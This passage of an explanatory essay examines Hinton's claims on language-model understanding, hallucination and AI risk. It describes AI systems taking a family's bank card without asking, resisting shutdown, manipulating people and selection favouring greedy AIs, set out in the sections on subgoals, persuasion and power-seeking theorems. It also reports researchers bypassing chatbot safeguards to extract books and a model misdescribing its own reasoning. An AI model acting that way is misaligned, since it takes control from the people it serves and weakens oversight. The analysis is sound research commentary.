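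Hinton thinks GPT-4 refutes this simply by having learned language. He was harsher in a January 2026 lecture at Queen's University in Canada, where, according to Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton: Living with Alien Beings* (2026), he called Chomsky a cult leader whose followers must accept the obvious falsehood that language isn't learned. This is unfair to Chomsky, who agrees that children learn their vocabulary and the particular grammar of English or Chinese, but holds that the general plan behind all grammars is innate.

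Hinton's better point is that Chomsky concentrated on syntax, when the main thing to explain about language is meaning. Chomsky wants to know why certain constructions occur in no human language. Hinton compares this to insisting that nobody understands cars until they can say why no car has five wheels, when the main thing to understand is why pressing the accelerator makes a car go faster.

He also complains that Chomsky's idea of statistics was too narrow. In 1957 Chomsky observed that "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical and its reverse is not. He argued that the two would be equally unlikely under a statistical model, because neither had ever occurred. This is true of a table of word counts. But in 2000 the computer scientist Fernando Pereira built a small statistical model that grouped words into classes, and under it Chomsky's sentence was about 200,000 times more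 probable than its reverse.

Experiments have also provided evidence against the claim about impossible languages. In *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024), Kallini and colleagues trained small models on English and on scrambled versions of it, including one that always put the marker for a verb's ending four words after the verb. The models learned ordinary English more easily.

The argument about children is stronger. A ten-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words, and GPT-3 had about 3,000 times as many to learn from, so its success doesn't show that a child could learn language without innate help. But this is a dispute about how people acquire language, and it gives no reason to deny understanding to a system that learned from far more words.

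### Symbols without meaning

The philosopher John Searle offered a more radical objection in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rule book. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The man looks up the characters by their shapes, copies out the characters the rules specify, and passes back perfect answers without understanding a word. Searle argued that a computer running a program does only what the man does, so it doesn't understand either.

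This also applies to neural networks, even though they have weights instead of rules. GPT-4 runs on digital computers, so a person with enough time and paper could do its calculations by hand and answer questions in a language they cannot read.

The usual reply is that the man is only one part of the system. If anything in the room understands Chinese, it is the whole system of man, rules and notes. The man himself doesn't have to understand it, just as no single neuron in a Chinese speaker's head does. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do everything in his head, and still wouldn't understand any Chinese. His opponents said that the man would then contain a second system, whose knowledge he couldn't access. The two sides have been arguing for over forty years.

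The scale of the computation gives some reason to distrust the intuition behind the story. GPT-3 does about 175 billion multiplications for each word fragment it produces. If the man did one multiplication a second, he would take more than 5,500 years to produce a single fragment. It is hard to have reliable intuitions about whether a process that long could involve understanding.

Searle assumes that the Chinese room gives perfect answers, so no test result could count against his argument. He denies that the room consciously grasps meaning as a speaker does, and Hinton's argument about features is not meant to show that language models do. Hinton defends machine experience with a separate argument in his later lectures.

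The "stochastic parrot" objection overlaps with Searle's but makes a claim about how models work. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) introduced the phrase and argued that any meaning in a language model's output comes from its readers. On this view, a model can learn from text how words relate to other words, but text gives it no access to the things the words are about. Hinton called this view a "crazy idea" in his MIT abstract.

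Researchers can test whether prediction teaches a network about the things behind the symbols. Li and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or any description of the board. After training, they could read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity. When they altered that activity to flip a piece, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. So it had built a working model of the game from sequences of moves alone. Othello is a small and perfectly regular world, and the result doesn't prove that the same happens with subjects like kitchens or marriages, but it does refute the view that predicting sequences can never yield more than facts about sequences.

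### Inside a working chatbot

Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic did something similar with a commercial language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they replaced parts of the model with a substitute whose features are easier to interpret, then traced which features affected which others.

The model answered "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Before answering, it activated features for Texas, which the question did not mention. When the researchers replaced these with features for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". The model had taken two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, rather than just remembering that Dallas and Austin go together.

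The model could also plan ahead, although it was trained only to predict the next word. When it was given the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in "grab it", it activated features for "rabbit" before writing any of the second line, and then wrote a line that led up to that word. When researchers suppressed those features, it wrote a line ending in "habit" instead.

These experiments are the best support so far for Hinton's claim about mechanism, because the researchers changed the features and the answers changed accordingly. But the substitute only approximates the real model, and the method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

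Another of their findings counts against the claim that people and models work alike. To add 36 and 59, the model used one pathway to estimate the sum and another to work out that it ends in 5. When asked how it got 95, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school, which it had not used. GPT-4's sensible explanation of the painted rooms is therefore no evidence of how it reached its answer. People also often misdescribe their own thinking, but nobody who had been taught to carry would add in quite this way.

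### How deep does the understanding go?

In an online exchange with Hinton in November 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that language models have some understanding, but that it is limited and superficial. Otherwise, he argued, they wouldn't make so many mistakes that defy common sense. The Financial Times reported his view that current systems are "dumber than cats".

LeCun's main reason is the poverty of text. By his estimate, a large language model reads about 10¹³ word fragments, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for some 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about 20 million bytes a second:

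16,000 × 3,600 × 20,000,000 ≈ 10¹⁵ bytes

The child has therefore taken in about fifty times as much data, nearly all of it about the physical world. But bytes are a crude measure, because most of what the eye receives repeats what it received a moment earlier, while people write text mainly to tell each other things. LeCun has also underestimated text before. In 2022 he said that no amount of it would teach a model that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, but chatbots were soon able to answer such questions.

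Most evidence that models' understanding can be superficial comes from changing the wording of problems. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues added irrelevant remarks to school arithmetic questions. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are small. The total is still 190, but several models subtracted the five small ones, apparently because numbers mentioned late in such questions usually matter. Such remarks cut the tested models' accuracy by up to 65 per cent.

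Bedi and colleagues (2025) found the same weakness in medicine. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, they replaced the right answer in multiple-choice questions with "none of the other answers". Someone who can work out the diagnosis should still be able to answer. Accuracy fell by about 9 percentage points for the most robust model they tested and by 38 for the least robust. Fair Observer's *Where Is the AGI in LLMs if They Cannot Cross the River?* (2025) describes GPT-4 and GPT-4o struggling with three versions of the river-crossing puzzle, although the standard version surely appeared many times in their training data.

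These failures mean that high scores on familiar questions overstated what those models could do. The models may still have had relevant features, since a system can work out one answer properly and rely on a familiar pattern for the next. Most of these tests also used models from 2024 or earlier, and in the medical study the models built for step-by-step reasoning held up best.

Language models have since passed a much harder test of performance in mathematics. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, and scored high enough for a gold medal. The problems were new, so the models had no published answers to copy. They had to write complete proofs, which former medallists graded for OpenAI and the contest's coordinators graded for Google. A system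 that could only imitate the look of a proof would not have earned full marks on five problems.

This is far stronger evidence than the painted rooms puzzle that models can reason about something new. It doesn't help answer Searle's question about consciousness. It also doesn't settle LeCun's comparison with cats, which is partly about acting in the physical world, because skill at writing proofs doesn't help with physical tasks such as carrying a full cup across a room.

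## Are a language model's invented facts like human false memories?

Language models sometimes state falsehoods that sound right, such as the title of a thesis that nobody wrote. Most researchers call these errors hallucinations, and critics often cite them as evidence that the models understand nothing. Hinton prefers "confabulation", the psychologists' word for sincerely producing false details while rebuilding a memory. According to *Latest Speech by the "Father of AI" Geoffrey Hinton*, he told his Oxford audience that brains, like language models, store knowledge in weights, and that people are often confidently wrong about details.

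A neural network stores each thing it learns as slight changes to many weights, which also hold everything else it has learned. It has no exact copy to retrieve, as a computer does when it opens a file. To recall something, it has to generate it again, and the result leans towards whatever is plausible given the rest of what it has learned. On this account, the same process produces both true and false memories. According to Stellar Moments' summary of his Hobart lecture, Hinton concluded that there is no hard line between sounding plausible and making things up.

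Memory researchers accept the part of Hinton's comparison that concerns people. In *Ciara Greene on the quirks and complexities of human episodic memory* (Middlebrooks, 2025), Greene, who studies memory, says that memories are reconstructed and that errors are a side effect of that process. If false memories don't show that people lack understanding, invented facts alone can't show that models lack it. This removes an objection to the claim that models understand, but the positive case, that predicting text well requires understanding it, needs other evidence.

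### John Dean and the tapes

Hinton's example was John Dean, who had been counsel to President Nixon. In June 1973 Dean testified to the Senate committee investigating Watergate, where burglars working for Nixon's campaign had broken into the Democratic Party's offices. His 245-page opening statement described dozens of meetings. He had kept no diary, and used newspaper cuttings to work out what he had been doing. Some writers called him "the human tape recorder". Soon after his testimony, the committee learned that a tape recorder had been running in Nixon's office.

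In *John Dean's Memory*, Neisser (1981) compared Dean's account of two meetings with the published transcripts. The first meeting was on 15 September 1972, just after a grand jury had indicted only seven people, none of them senior. Dean testified that Nixon asked him to sit down, told him he had done a good job, and was pleased that the case had stopped with Gordon Liddy, one of the seven. Dean also remembered warning that the cover-up might unravel one day.

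Almost none of this matches the transcript. Nixon did not open with praise, and Dean gave no warning. Dean instead predicted that "nothing is going to come crashing down". Nixon did compliment him later in the meeting on "putting your fingers in the leaks", but Dean forgot that striking phrase. Neisser thought Dean was remembering the meeting as it should have gone. Dean's memory of being invited to sit down may have come from general knowledge of how such meetings begin, although Nixon could have invited him with a gesture.

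Dean did much better on the first hour of the meeting of 21 March 1973. He had prepared that hour as a report to the president and probably went over it many times afterwards. He correctly recalled warning of a "cancer" on the presidency, but wrongly recalled adding that it would kill the president. He barely mentioned what happened after Nixon's chief of staff, Robert Haldeman, came in.

During that meeting Nixon said several times that he could find a million dollars to pay the blackmailers. Dean remembered the offer but dated it to 13 March, and the transcript for that day contains no such remark. Brown-Schmidt and Benjamin (2018), in a review of research on memory for conversation, quote Dean's claim that he could "very vividly recall" Nixon rolling back his chair and leaning over to Haldeman as he made the offer.

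Yet Dean was right about the important facts. There was a cover-up, Nixon knew about it and was willing to pay for silence, and his most senior aides went to prison. Neisser coined the word "repisodic" for memories like Dean's, which seem to record one episode but represent a series of similar ones. Dean was most reliable about what had happened repeatedly or what he had rehearsed.

The case supports Hinton well, since Dean plainly understood the events he misreported. But he was one man with a great deal at stake, and Neisser guessed that ambition made him reconstruct more than most people would. The meetings Dean distorted were also real. Both of the meetings Neisser checked took place, and so did the one on 13 March, so his evidence doesn't support the claim in Stellar Moments' summary of the Hobart lecture that Dean described meetings "that never happened".

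### Marcus's chicken

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of neural networks, attacked the comparison two weeks before the Oxford lecture. He was replying to a clip from Hinton's Toronto talk of October 2023, where professors and students asked Hinton whether AI actually understands (Sorensen, 2023, *Geoffrey Hinton talks "responsible AI" at a packed Convocation Hall event*). In the clip, Hinton used Marcus as an example of human confabulation. He said Marcus thinks that networks paste together text from the web because Marcus doesn't know how they work and is "just kind of making up how he thinks it works".

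Marcus answered that people make mistakes but rarely invent things wholesale. ChatGPT had falsely stated that he owned a pet chicken called Henrietta, and he had never met a person who would make up something like that except as a joke. He suspected that the program had mixed him up with Gary Oswalt, who illustrated a book called *Henrietta Gets a Nest*. He added that two systems can make the same kind of error through quite different mechanisms.

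Marcus's explanation of Henrietta fits Hinton's account fairly well. If similar names have similar feature vectors, a model can attribute facts about one Gary to another, and people mix up similar names too. Healthy people can also come to remember whole events that never happened. In a 1995 experiment, Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell told 24 adults that a relative remembered them getting lost in a shopping mall as children. About a quarter came to remember it, at least in part. But that took a false story that seemed to come from a relative, whereas a chatbot may invent a fact when simply asked a question. Marcus is right about how often people do this, though he overstates how much the error differs from human ones.

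He also objected that good performance does not prove understanding. He allowed that language models might have some shallow understanding, but not the deep kind, which in his view requires explicit knowledge of time, space, causes and objects. He thinks the models hallucinate because they only approximate their data. Hinton replies with his general account of understanding as the interaction of features.

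The Henrietta error is poor evidence for either of them. A professor could plausibly own a chicken, so the error shows that ChatGPT lacked a fact, not that it failed to understand what chickens or professors are. Marcus has better evidence in errors that anyone who understood the question would avoid. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it always answered 2 or 3 instead of 1. But even this error has a partly technical cause, because the model receives words in chunks rather than letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model trained to reason step by step, spelled the word out and got it right.

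### How much text do the weights hold?

Marcus's remaining objection was about memorisation. Hinton had said of language models that "they're not storing any text". Marcus replied that he had never meant they literally stored it, and pointed to the *New York Times*'s lawsuit against OpenAI, which included a hundred examples of ChatGPT reproducing long stretches of the newspaper's articles when given short openings. Hinton held to his view in a February 2026 interview, saying that a neural network "won't literally remember the data at all" and instead finds regularities that it can apply to new cases (transcribed in The Singju Post, 2026).

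Researchers usually test for memorisation by taking a passage of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a model's training text. They give the model the first 50 and check whether it produces the next 50 exactly, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper and colleagues (2025) measured the probability of such matches for 200 books and 14 open-weight models. The large versions of Meta's Llama 3 and 3.1 seemed to have memorised most of several books, and a few in their entirety, while smaller models had memorised much less. Models from different companies had often memorised the same passages, probably in some cases because other documents quote them.

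Commercial chatbots have safeguards against reciting copyrighted text, so it was unclear whether the finding applied to them. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening of a book, asked it to go on, and counted only long stretches that matched the original almost word for word. In the best runs, they recovered these shares of the first Harry Potter novel:

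| Model | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% |

The figures can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers used different settings for each and had to bypass the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1. The Harry Potter result isn't typical. Most attempts on the eleven copyrighted books recovered 10 per cent or less, even though the team mostly chose books that Llama had memorised heavily. The method still worked on some of the systems in December 2025, three months after the researchers had warned the companies.

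Tests that require an exact match also miss some copying. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) reports one passage that a model had zero probability of producing word for word, but an 86 per cent probability of producing with at most five small edits. In the same experiments, larger models generally reproduced more, and *The Great Gatsby* was far easier to extract than Virginia Woolf's *Orlando*.

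Hinton is right that networks don't store their data as written copies. Someone who knows a poem by heart has no written copy in their head either, and when a network reproduces a passage with a word or two changed, the result looks much like human recitation. But that person does remember the poem, so it is wrong to say that networks don't remember their data at all. The distinction also has legal consequences. A German court ruled that text memorised in a model's weights can itself be an infringing copy, though that ruling was under appeal when Ahmed and colleagues published.

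Memorisation also counts against the comparison with Dean. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could reproduce nearly all of a novel, while Dean could not reproduce the gist of a fifty-minute conversation that he considered momentous. The model's memory for some texts is far more exact than his, and more exact than nearly anyone's.

### Why models guess

Repetition makes a text easier to memorise and a fact easier to get right. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

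They traced such errors to both stages of training. In the first, the model learns to match the patterns of a huge body of text. Kalai and colleagues proved that even if every statement in that text were true, a model that matched it well would still produce some falsehoods. They imagined using the model to sort true statements from plausible false ones, in an even mixture, by calling a statement true if the model gives it more than a certain probability. The rate at which the model writes falsehoods then has a lower limit:

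error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − V/E − δ

V/E is the number of valid answers divided by the number of wrong ones, which is tiny for birthdays because there are 364 wrong dates for every right one. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is. A well-calibrated model is right about 70 per cent of the time when it gives a probability of 70 per cent. The first stage of training rewards calibration, so δ is normally small too. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from a pattern, so if the date is missing from the training text, the model can only guess whether a given date is right, and its error rate is one half. The formula then puts its error rate when writing a date close to one.

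Kalai and colleagues also estimated how many such gaps to expect. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. This draws on Alan Turing's idea that the share of items seen only once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, because it appears so often. Dean similarly remembered what Nixon said repeatedly, but lost or altered much of the rest.

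A model could avoid these errors by admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it used only a fixed list of answers and a calculator, and otherwise replied "I don't know". *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on every input. But the proof defines hallucination as any mismatch with the correct answer, so it doesn't rule out a model that declines to answer.

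The second stage of training is supposed to make models more truthful, but the usual tests reward guessing over saying "I don't know". Suppose a model has a 30 per cent chance of guessing a date correctly. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, guessing averages 0.3 points and "I don't know" scores zero. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. They proposed that test instructions state a penalty for wrong answers. If each error lost nine points, the same guess would average 0.3 − 0.7 × 9, or −6 points, and guessing would score better than "I don't know" only when the model was more than 90 per cent sure.

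Human judges add to the problem. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), people who rate answers for training often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so models learn to sound sure.

A language model's error rate depends on how obscure the questions are, whether the model can search the web, and how often it declines to answer, so there is no single current figure. In September 2025, OpenAI compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24 per cent right and 75 per cent wrong, and almost never declined. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22 per cent right and only 26 per cent wrong, because it declined to answer the other 52 per cent. A ranking by correct answers alone would put the older model first, although it was wrong nearly three times as often.

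### Bluffing or misremembering?

Kalai and colleagues compare a hallucinating model to a student bluffing in an exam, while Hinton compares it to a person confabulating. Unlike someone who confabulates, a student who bluffs knows that the answer is a guess. So a model's inventions resemble Dean's only if nothing inside the model marks them as doubtful.

Language models often have some indication of whether their answers are right. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites evidence that larger models can judge their own answers and are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. But what the models write doesn't reliably reflect this. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after the first stage of its training and less so after the second. Many hallucinations are therefore closer to bluffs than Hinton's word "confabulation" suggests, though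 without the intention to deceive.

Dean's behaviour under questioning was somewhere in between. When Senator Howard Baker asked whether Nixon had said that no one in the White House had been indicted, Dean admitted, "I can't recall it." Baker kept asking for exact words, and Dean eventually supplied some that Nixon had not used. Neisser suggests Dean may have feared losing all credibility if he could not quote the president. The pressure on him was much like the scoring rule that rewards a model for guessing.

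Hinton's comparison therefore works best for how knowledge is stored. Brains and language models both reconstruct what they know from connection strengths, do better with what they have encountered often, and fill gaps with plausible details. The comparison is weaker for the checks people make before they speak. Most people asked for a stranger's birthday would immediately say they didn't know, rather than make up a date. Neurologists have long used the term "confabulation" for patients who do fill such gaps, often after damage to the front of the brain, which suggests that a healthy brain normally suppresses these inventions.

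Language models can have a check of this kind, but it may be crude. Lindsey and colleagues found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that made it decline questions by default, and other features, active for familiar names, that switched this refusal off. When asked for a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named the AlexNet paper, which he did not write. His name was probably familiar enough to switch off the refusal, even though the model could not correctly name anything he had written.

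## What dangers did Hinton list, and why did he expect a superintelligence to seek control?

Hinton sees two main risks in AI, according to a Financial Times column from that week. People can use it for bad purposes, and it may come to seek control for itself. In his Oxford lecture, he began with more immediate harms, some of which, such as job losses, don't require bad intentions.

### The nearer dangers

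Lofthouse gives the fullest account of the dangers Hinton listed. Hinton expected faked voices and videos to severely disrupt public debate, whether hostile states planted them or social media companies merely let them spread. He thought job losses would probably be huge, though nobody knew how huge, and might contribute to angry populism and even fascism. He expected surveillance like China's to become normal in many countries, and autonomous weapons to kill without a human making the decision. He also warned of cybercrime, deliberate pandemics and discrimination.

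| Danger | A fact from 2026 |
|---|---|
| Faked media | Advertisers spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in November's US midterm elections, over 3,000 times as much as in 2024. |
| Job losses | By the end of October, companies had attributed 208,000 layoffs since May 2023 to AI. |
| Mass surveillance | On 25 September a US appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. The dispute began when Anthropic sought assurances that the government would not use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. |
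| Autonomous weapons | By mid-June President Trump had signed a memorandum to speed up the use of AI for national security. |
| Cybercrime | On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. |
| Engineered pandemics | On 9 November Anthropic released its strongest model with biology safeguards, and made biomedical researchers apply for a version without them. |
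| Discrimination | On 1 January an Illinois law took effect that forbids employers to use AI in ways that discriminate against workers or applicants. |

Not all of this is evidence of harm. The advertising total, which Nieman Lab reported in November 2026, covers everything from substitutes for stock footage to a speech that a candidate never gave. Goldman Sachs's layoff count, reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), relies on the companies' own explanations, and a company may prefer blaming AI to admitting that it hired too many people. Goldman also estimated that data-centre construction had added 319,000 jobs above the usual trend. The British agency found the cyberattacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel, according to CyberScoop in November 2026. Anthropic's biology safeguards are evidence that a developer takes the danger of engineered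 pandemics seriously, but not that anyone has used AI to start one.

Hinton was least pessimistic about discrimination, which he thought people could partly address. An employer can give a hiring program two applications that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the results. That test is much harder to run on a manager, who will remember the first application while reading the second.

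Gardels reports that Hinton's worst case for human misuse was a bad actor, "like Trump or Putin", taking over the most powerful models and redirecting them. A person would be in control, and the models would only have to follow instructions.

### Half the army by 2030?

According to Cherwell, Hinton also told the audience that the United States was planning for half of its military to be "robot soldiers" by 2030. American generals have made much lower forecasts in public. In 2014 General Robert Cone, then head of the US Army's training command, was considering whether robots could help shrink a brigade from about 4,000 soldiers to 3,000. He thought the change would need a scientific breakthrough, and he expected it between 2030 and 2040. Popular Science used the earliest date in its headline, *Robots May Replace One-Fourth Of U.S. Combat Soldiers By 2030, Says General*.

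Mark Milley, who had been the most senior US military officer until 2023 and had since retired, made a similar forecast five months after the Oxford lecture. He guessed that between a quarter and a third of the US military would be robotic in ten to fifteen years, the Army Times (2024) reported. Axios' *One-third of U.S. military could be robotic, Milley predicts* (2024) used the higher figure in its title.

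In August 2023, before Hinton spoke, the Pentagon announced its Replicator programme, which was meant to field several thousand cheap autonomous machines within two years. The United States has about 1.3 million troops on active duty, so that would be far less than half of its forces, even if each small drone counts as a soldier. Hinton was right that the military was moving towards such machines, but his figure of half looks like an exaggeration.

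Hinton had long called for an international ban on lethal autonomous weapons, but he has since become less certain about them. In June 2026, he told NBC News that drones' role in Ukraine's defence against Russia made the question "more complicated than I used to think", according to *Geoffrey Hinton rethinks AI's role in warfare after Ukraine conflict* (Çıtak, 2026). The American memorandum in the table was in the news the same week. The Executive Brief's *Geoffrey Hinton says Ukraine made military AI "more complicated"* quotes it as promising technical superiority over the country's rivals.

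### Why a helpful machine might want more control

Hinton considered the existential danger more serious than any of these. His argument for it starts from an ordinary task and does not assume that the machine is malicious or that anyone has given it a bad goal.

Suppose a family asks an AI assistant to get them to a wedding on an island by noon on Saturday. The assistant has to form subgoals, such as booking the train, then the ferry, then a taxi from the harbour. If it could not, the family would have to spell out every step, and the assistant would be of little use to them. Companies therefore have a strong incentive to build systems that can form subgoals.

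Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the ferry company cancels the crossing on Friday night. If the assistant has to wait for someone to wake up and approve a new payment, the remaining seats will be gone half the time, so the family has an 80 + 10 = 90 per cent chance of arriving on time. If the assistant has the family's bank card and can pay without asking, it finds new seats nine times out of ten, and the chance rises to 80 + 18 = 98 per cent.

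So control of the card is a useful subgoal. It would be just as useful if the family had asked for a birthday present or a roof repair, and access to their email would help with most of these tasks too. Staying switched on would also help, since an assistant turned off on Friday evening cannot rebook anything. The family didn't mention money or survival, but both help the assistant do what they asked. Hinton claims more generally that more control helps with almost any goal, and that a sufficiently intelligent agent will notice this. Mindplex's *Geoffrey Hinton on AI intelligence and superintelligence*, a report of another of his talks, calls control a "universal subgoal" and repeats his comparison with politicians.

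A good assistant would simply ask for the card, and the family could say no, or say yes and take it back after the wedding. The danger is an assistant that gets the card without asking or prevents the family from taking it back. The arithmetic so far shows only that control would help. To predict that the assistant will seize it, one also has to know what else the assistant cares about. If V is the value it puts on getting the family there on time, and C is the value it puts on not taking the card without permission, it will take the card only if

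0.98V − C > 0.90V

or, more simply, if C is less than 0.08V. An assistant with no concern for permission has a C of zero, and will take the card for even the slightest advantage. One that cares enough about permission will leave the card alone, however clever it is.

Cherwell's paraphrase omits this condition. In it, Hinton warns that AI's ability to create subgoals would "inevitably" increase its power. The argument supports only the claim that a capable agent will have a reason to seek control and will act on that reason unless something in its aims outweighs it.

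### Persuasion instead of force

Hinton argues that a superintelligence could get people to act for it, in answer to the common objection that a program cannot take over anything because it has no body and people can always pull the plug. Lofthouse reports that he thought a takeover particularly likely if superintelligent systems manipulated people to acquire more power. In a talk for *MIT Technology Review* in May 2023, Hinton had pointed out that a person who can manipulate others can invade a building in Washington without going there.

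Language models can already change people's minds. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate political and social questions online, some against another person and some against GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, such as age and political leaning, it was more persuasive in 64 per cent of the cases where one side did better than the other. The debates were short, and participants lost nothing by changing their minds. Persuading an engineer to hand over control of a power station is much harder, and nobody can test how well a superintelligence would do at it.

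A superintelligence might not need to deceive anyone to avoid being switched off. If hospitals and banks came to depend on an AI, switching it off would do immediate harm, so its owners would have a strong reason to wait. According to Lofthouse, Hinton's final warning was that "no one will turn it off".

According to Gardels, Hinton also said that history offers little evidence of lesser intelligences escaping domination by a superior one. In other talks he has allowed one exception, a baby, which controls its mother by crying. But mothers evolved over a very long time to respond to that cry, and nothing similar has happened between people and machines.

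The remark is less decisive than it sounds. Most of the evidence is about people and animals, but people designed AI and decided what it would be rewarded for, which no animal did for the human brain. Among people, the most intelligent are often not in charge, because power also depends on money, law, numbers and who arrived first. A large enough advantage in intelligence might overcome all of these, as it did with animals, but we can't tell from the historical pattern how large it would have to be.

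### Competition between machines

Hinton gave a second reason to expect superintelligences to seek control, which applies even if none of them works out that control is useful. If several superintelligences compete for resources such as computing power, the ones that grab the most will be able to learn the most and make the most copies of themselves. Any tendency towards self-preservation or aggression will then spread, whether or not anyone intended it. Hinton thought they would start to behave like chimpanzees. According to Lofthouse, Hinton also feared they would destroy natural resources in fighting each other.

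Natural selection occurs when individuals differ, their copies inherit the differences, and the differences affect how many copies are made. Even a small advantage can then spread. Suppose one AI in a hundred is slightly greedier for computing power than the rest, and so makes 5 per cent more copies in each round of copying. The greedier AIs will be in the majority after 95 rounds and make up about 94 per cent of the total after 150. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that such selection would favour selfish systems.

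At present, though, companies decide how many copies of a model to run, and their customers mostly pay for models that do as they ask. This is closer to dog breeding, which favoured obedience, than to natural selection. Selection would reward greed for its own sake only once the systems were getting resources without human approval, and by then people would already have lost some control. So the competition argument better explains how a partial loss of control could get worse than how it would begin. The exception is a race between companies or armies, in which people might choose the more aggressive system because they fear a rival will.

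### Earlier versions of the argument

Hinton came late to the subgoal argument, which the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had made in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). Omohundro argued that an AI with a harmless goal could still do harm. He imagined a robot whose only goal was to win at chess. Unless its designers took special care, it would resist being switched off, because it could not win games while off, and it would try to acquire more resources. He called such tendencies "drives" and defined them as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

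The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he calls a subgoal convergent if achieving it would raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue such a subgoal, though he doesn't claim that every agent will do so in every situation. He also disliked Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Most people file a tax return to avoid trouble, for example, without having a drive to file one.

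Bostrom also gives survival as an example, but survival may take an unfamiliar form for software. A program that can be copied need not preserve any particular copy. It has more reason to protect its final goals, because a future version with different goals would stop working towards the present ones. Bostrom lists exceptions to this as well. For instance, an agent might adopt keeping promises as a new goal so that others could trust it enough to make deals.

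Hinton's argument also depends on something like Bostrom's other main claim, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom's example of a possible goal is counting the grains of sand on Boracay. Without the thesis, one could hope that a superintelligence would be wise enough to be kind. However, the thesis concerns only which minds are possible, not which ones engineers are likely to build.

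### What the theorems prove

For years the argument rested on examples like the chess robot. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021) expressed part of it mathematically. The paper models a simplified world with a fixed set of states, where an agent's actions move it from one state to another. A reward function represents a goal by giving each state a number. The optimal agent for that goal acts to collect the most reward over time.

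The power of a state s is then, roughly, how well an agent starting there could do on average, across many possible goals R:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average over R of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the most reward the agent can collect from s onwards. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and is close to 1 for a patient agent. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for already being in s, because the agent cannot change it. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step.

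Suppose an agent stands between two doors. Going through the left door turns it off permanently. The right door leads to a room from which it can go to any one of three places and stay there. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, being off has a power of 0.5, the average of one such number, and being in the room has a power of 0.75, the average of the largest of three.

The agent's choice follows from the same counting. Each of the four final states is equally likely to have the highest reward, and three of them are behind the right door, so a patient optimal agent will go right for three goals out of four. If there were 99 places behind that door, it would go right for 99 goals out of a hundred. The agent doesn't need to fear being off to choose this way, because being off is only one outcome and staying on keeps many others available.

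The published theorems are more general and do not assume that the rewards are independent. They assume a certain symmetry in the world, where the options on one side include a rearranged version of those on the other. The optimal agent then prefers the side with more options for most ways of shuffling rewards among the states.

This proves that control helps with most goals, if every goal in the set counts equally. But developers do not pick goals at random. They try to train models to stop when told to, and if they succeed, the model's goal belongs to the minority that favours the left door. The theorems also assume an agent that always acts optimally and knows exactly how its world works, and a trained network does neither. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power* (2022) extended the result to imperfect agents, provided that changing their goals can easily redirect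 what they do. Neither paper establishes what training will produce.

### LeCun's objection

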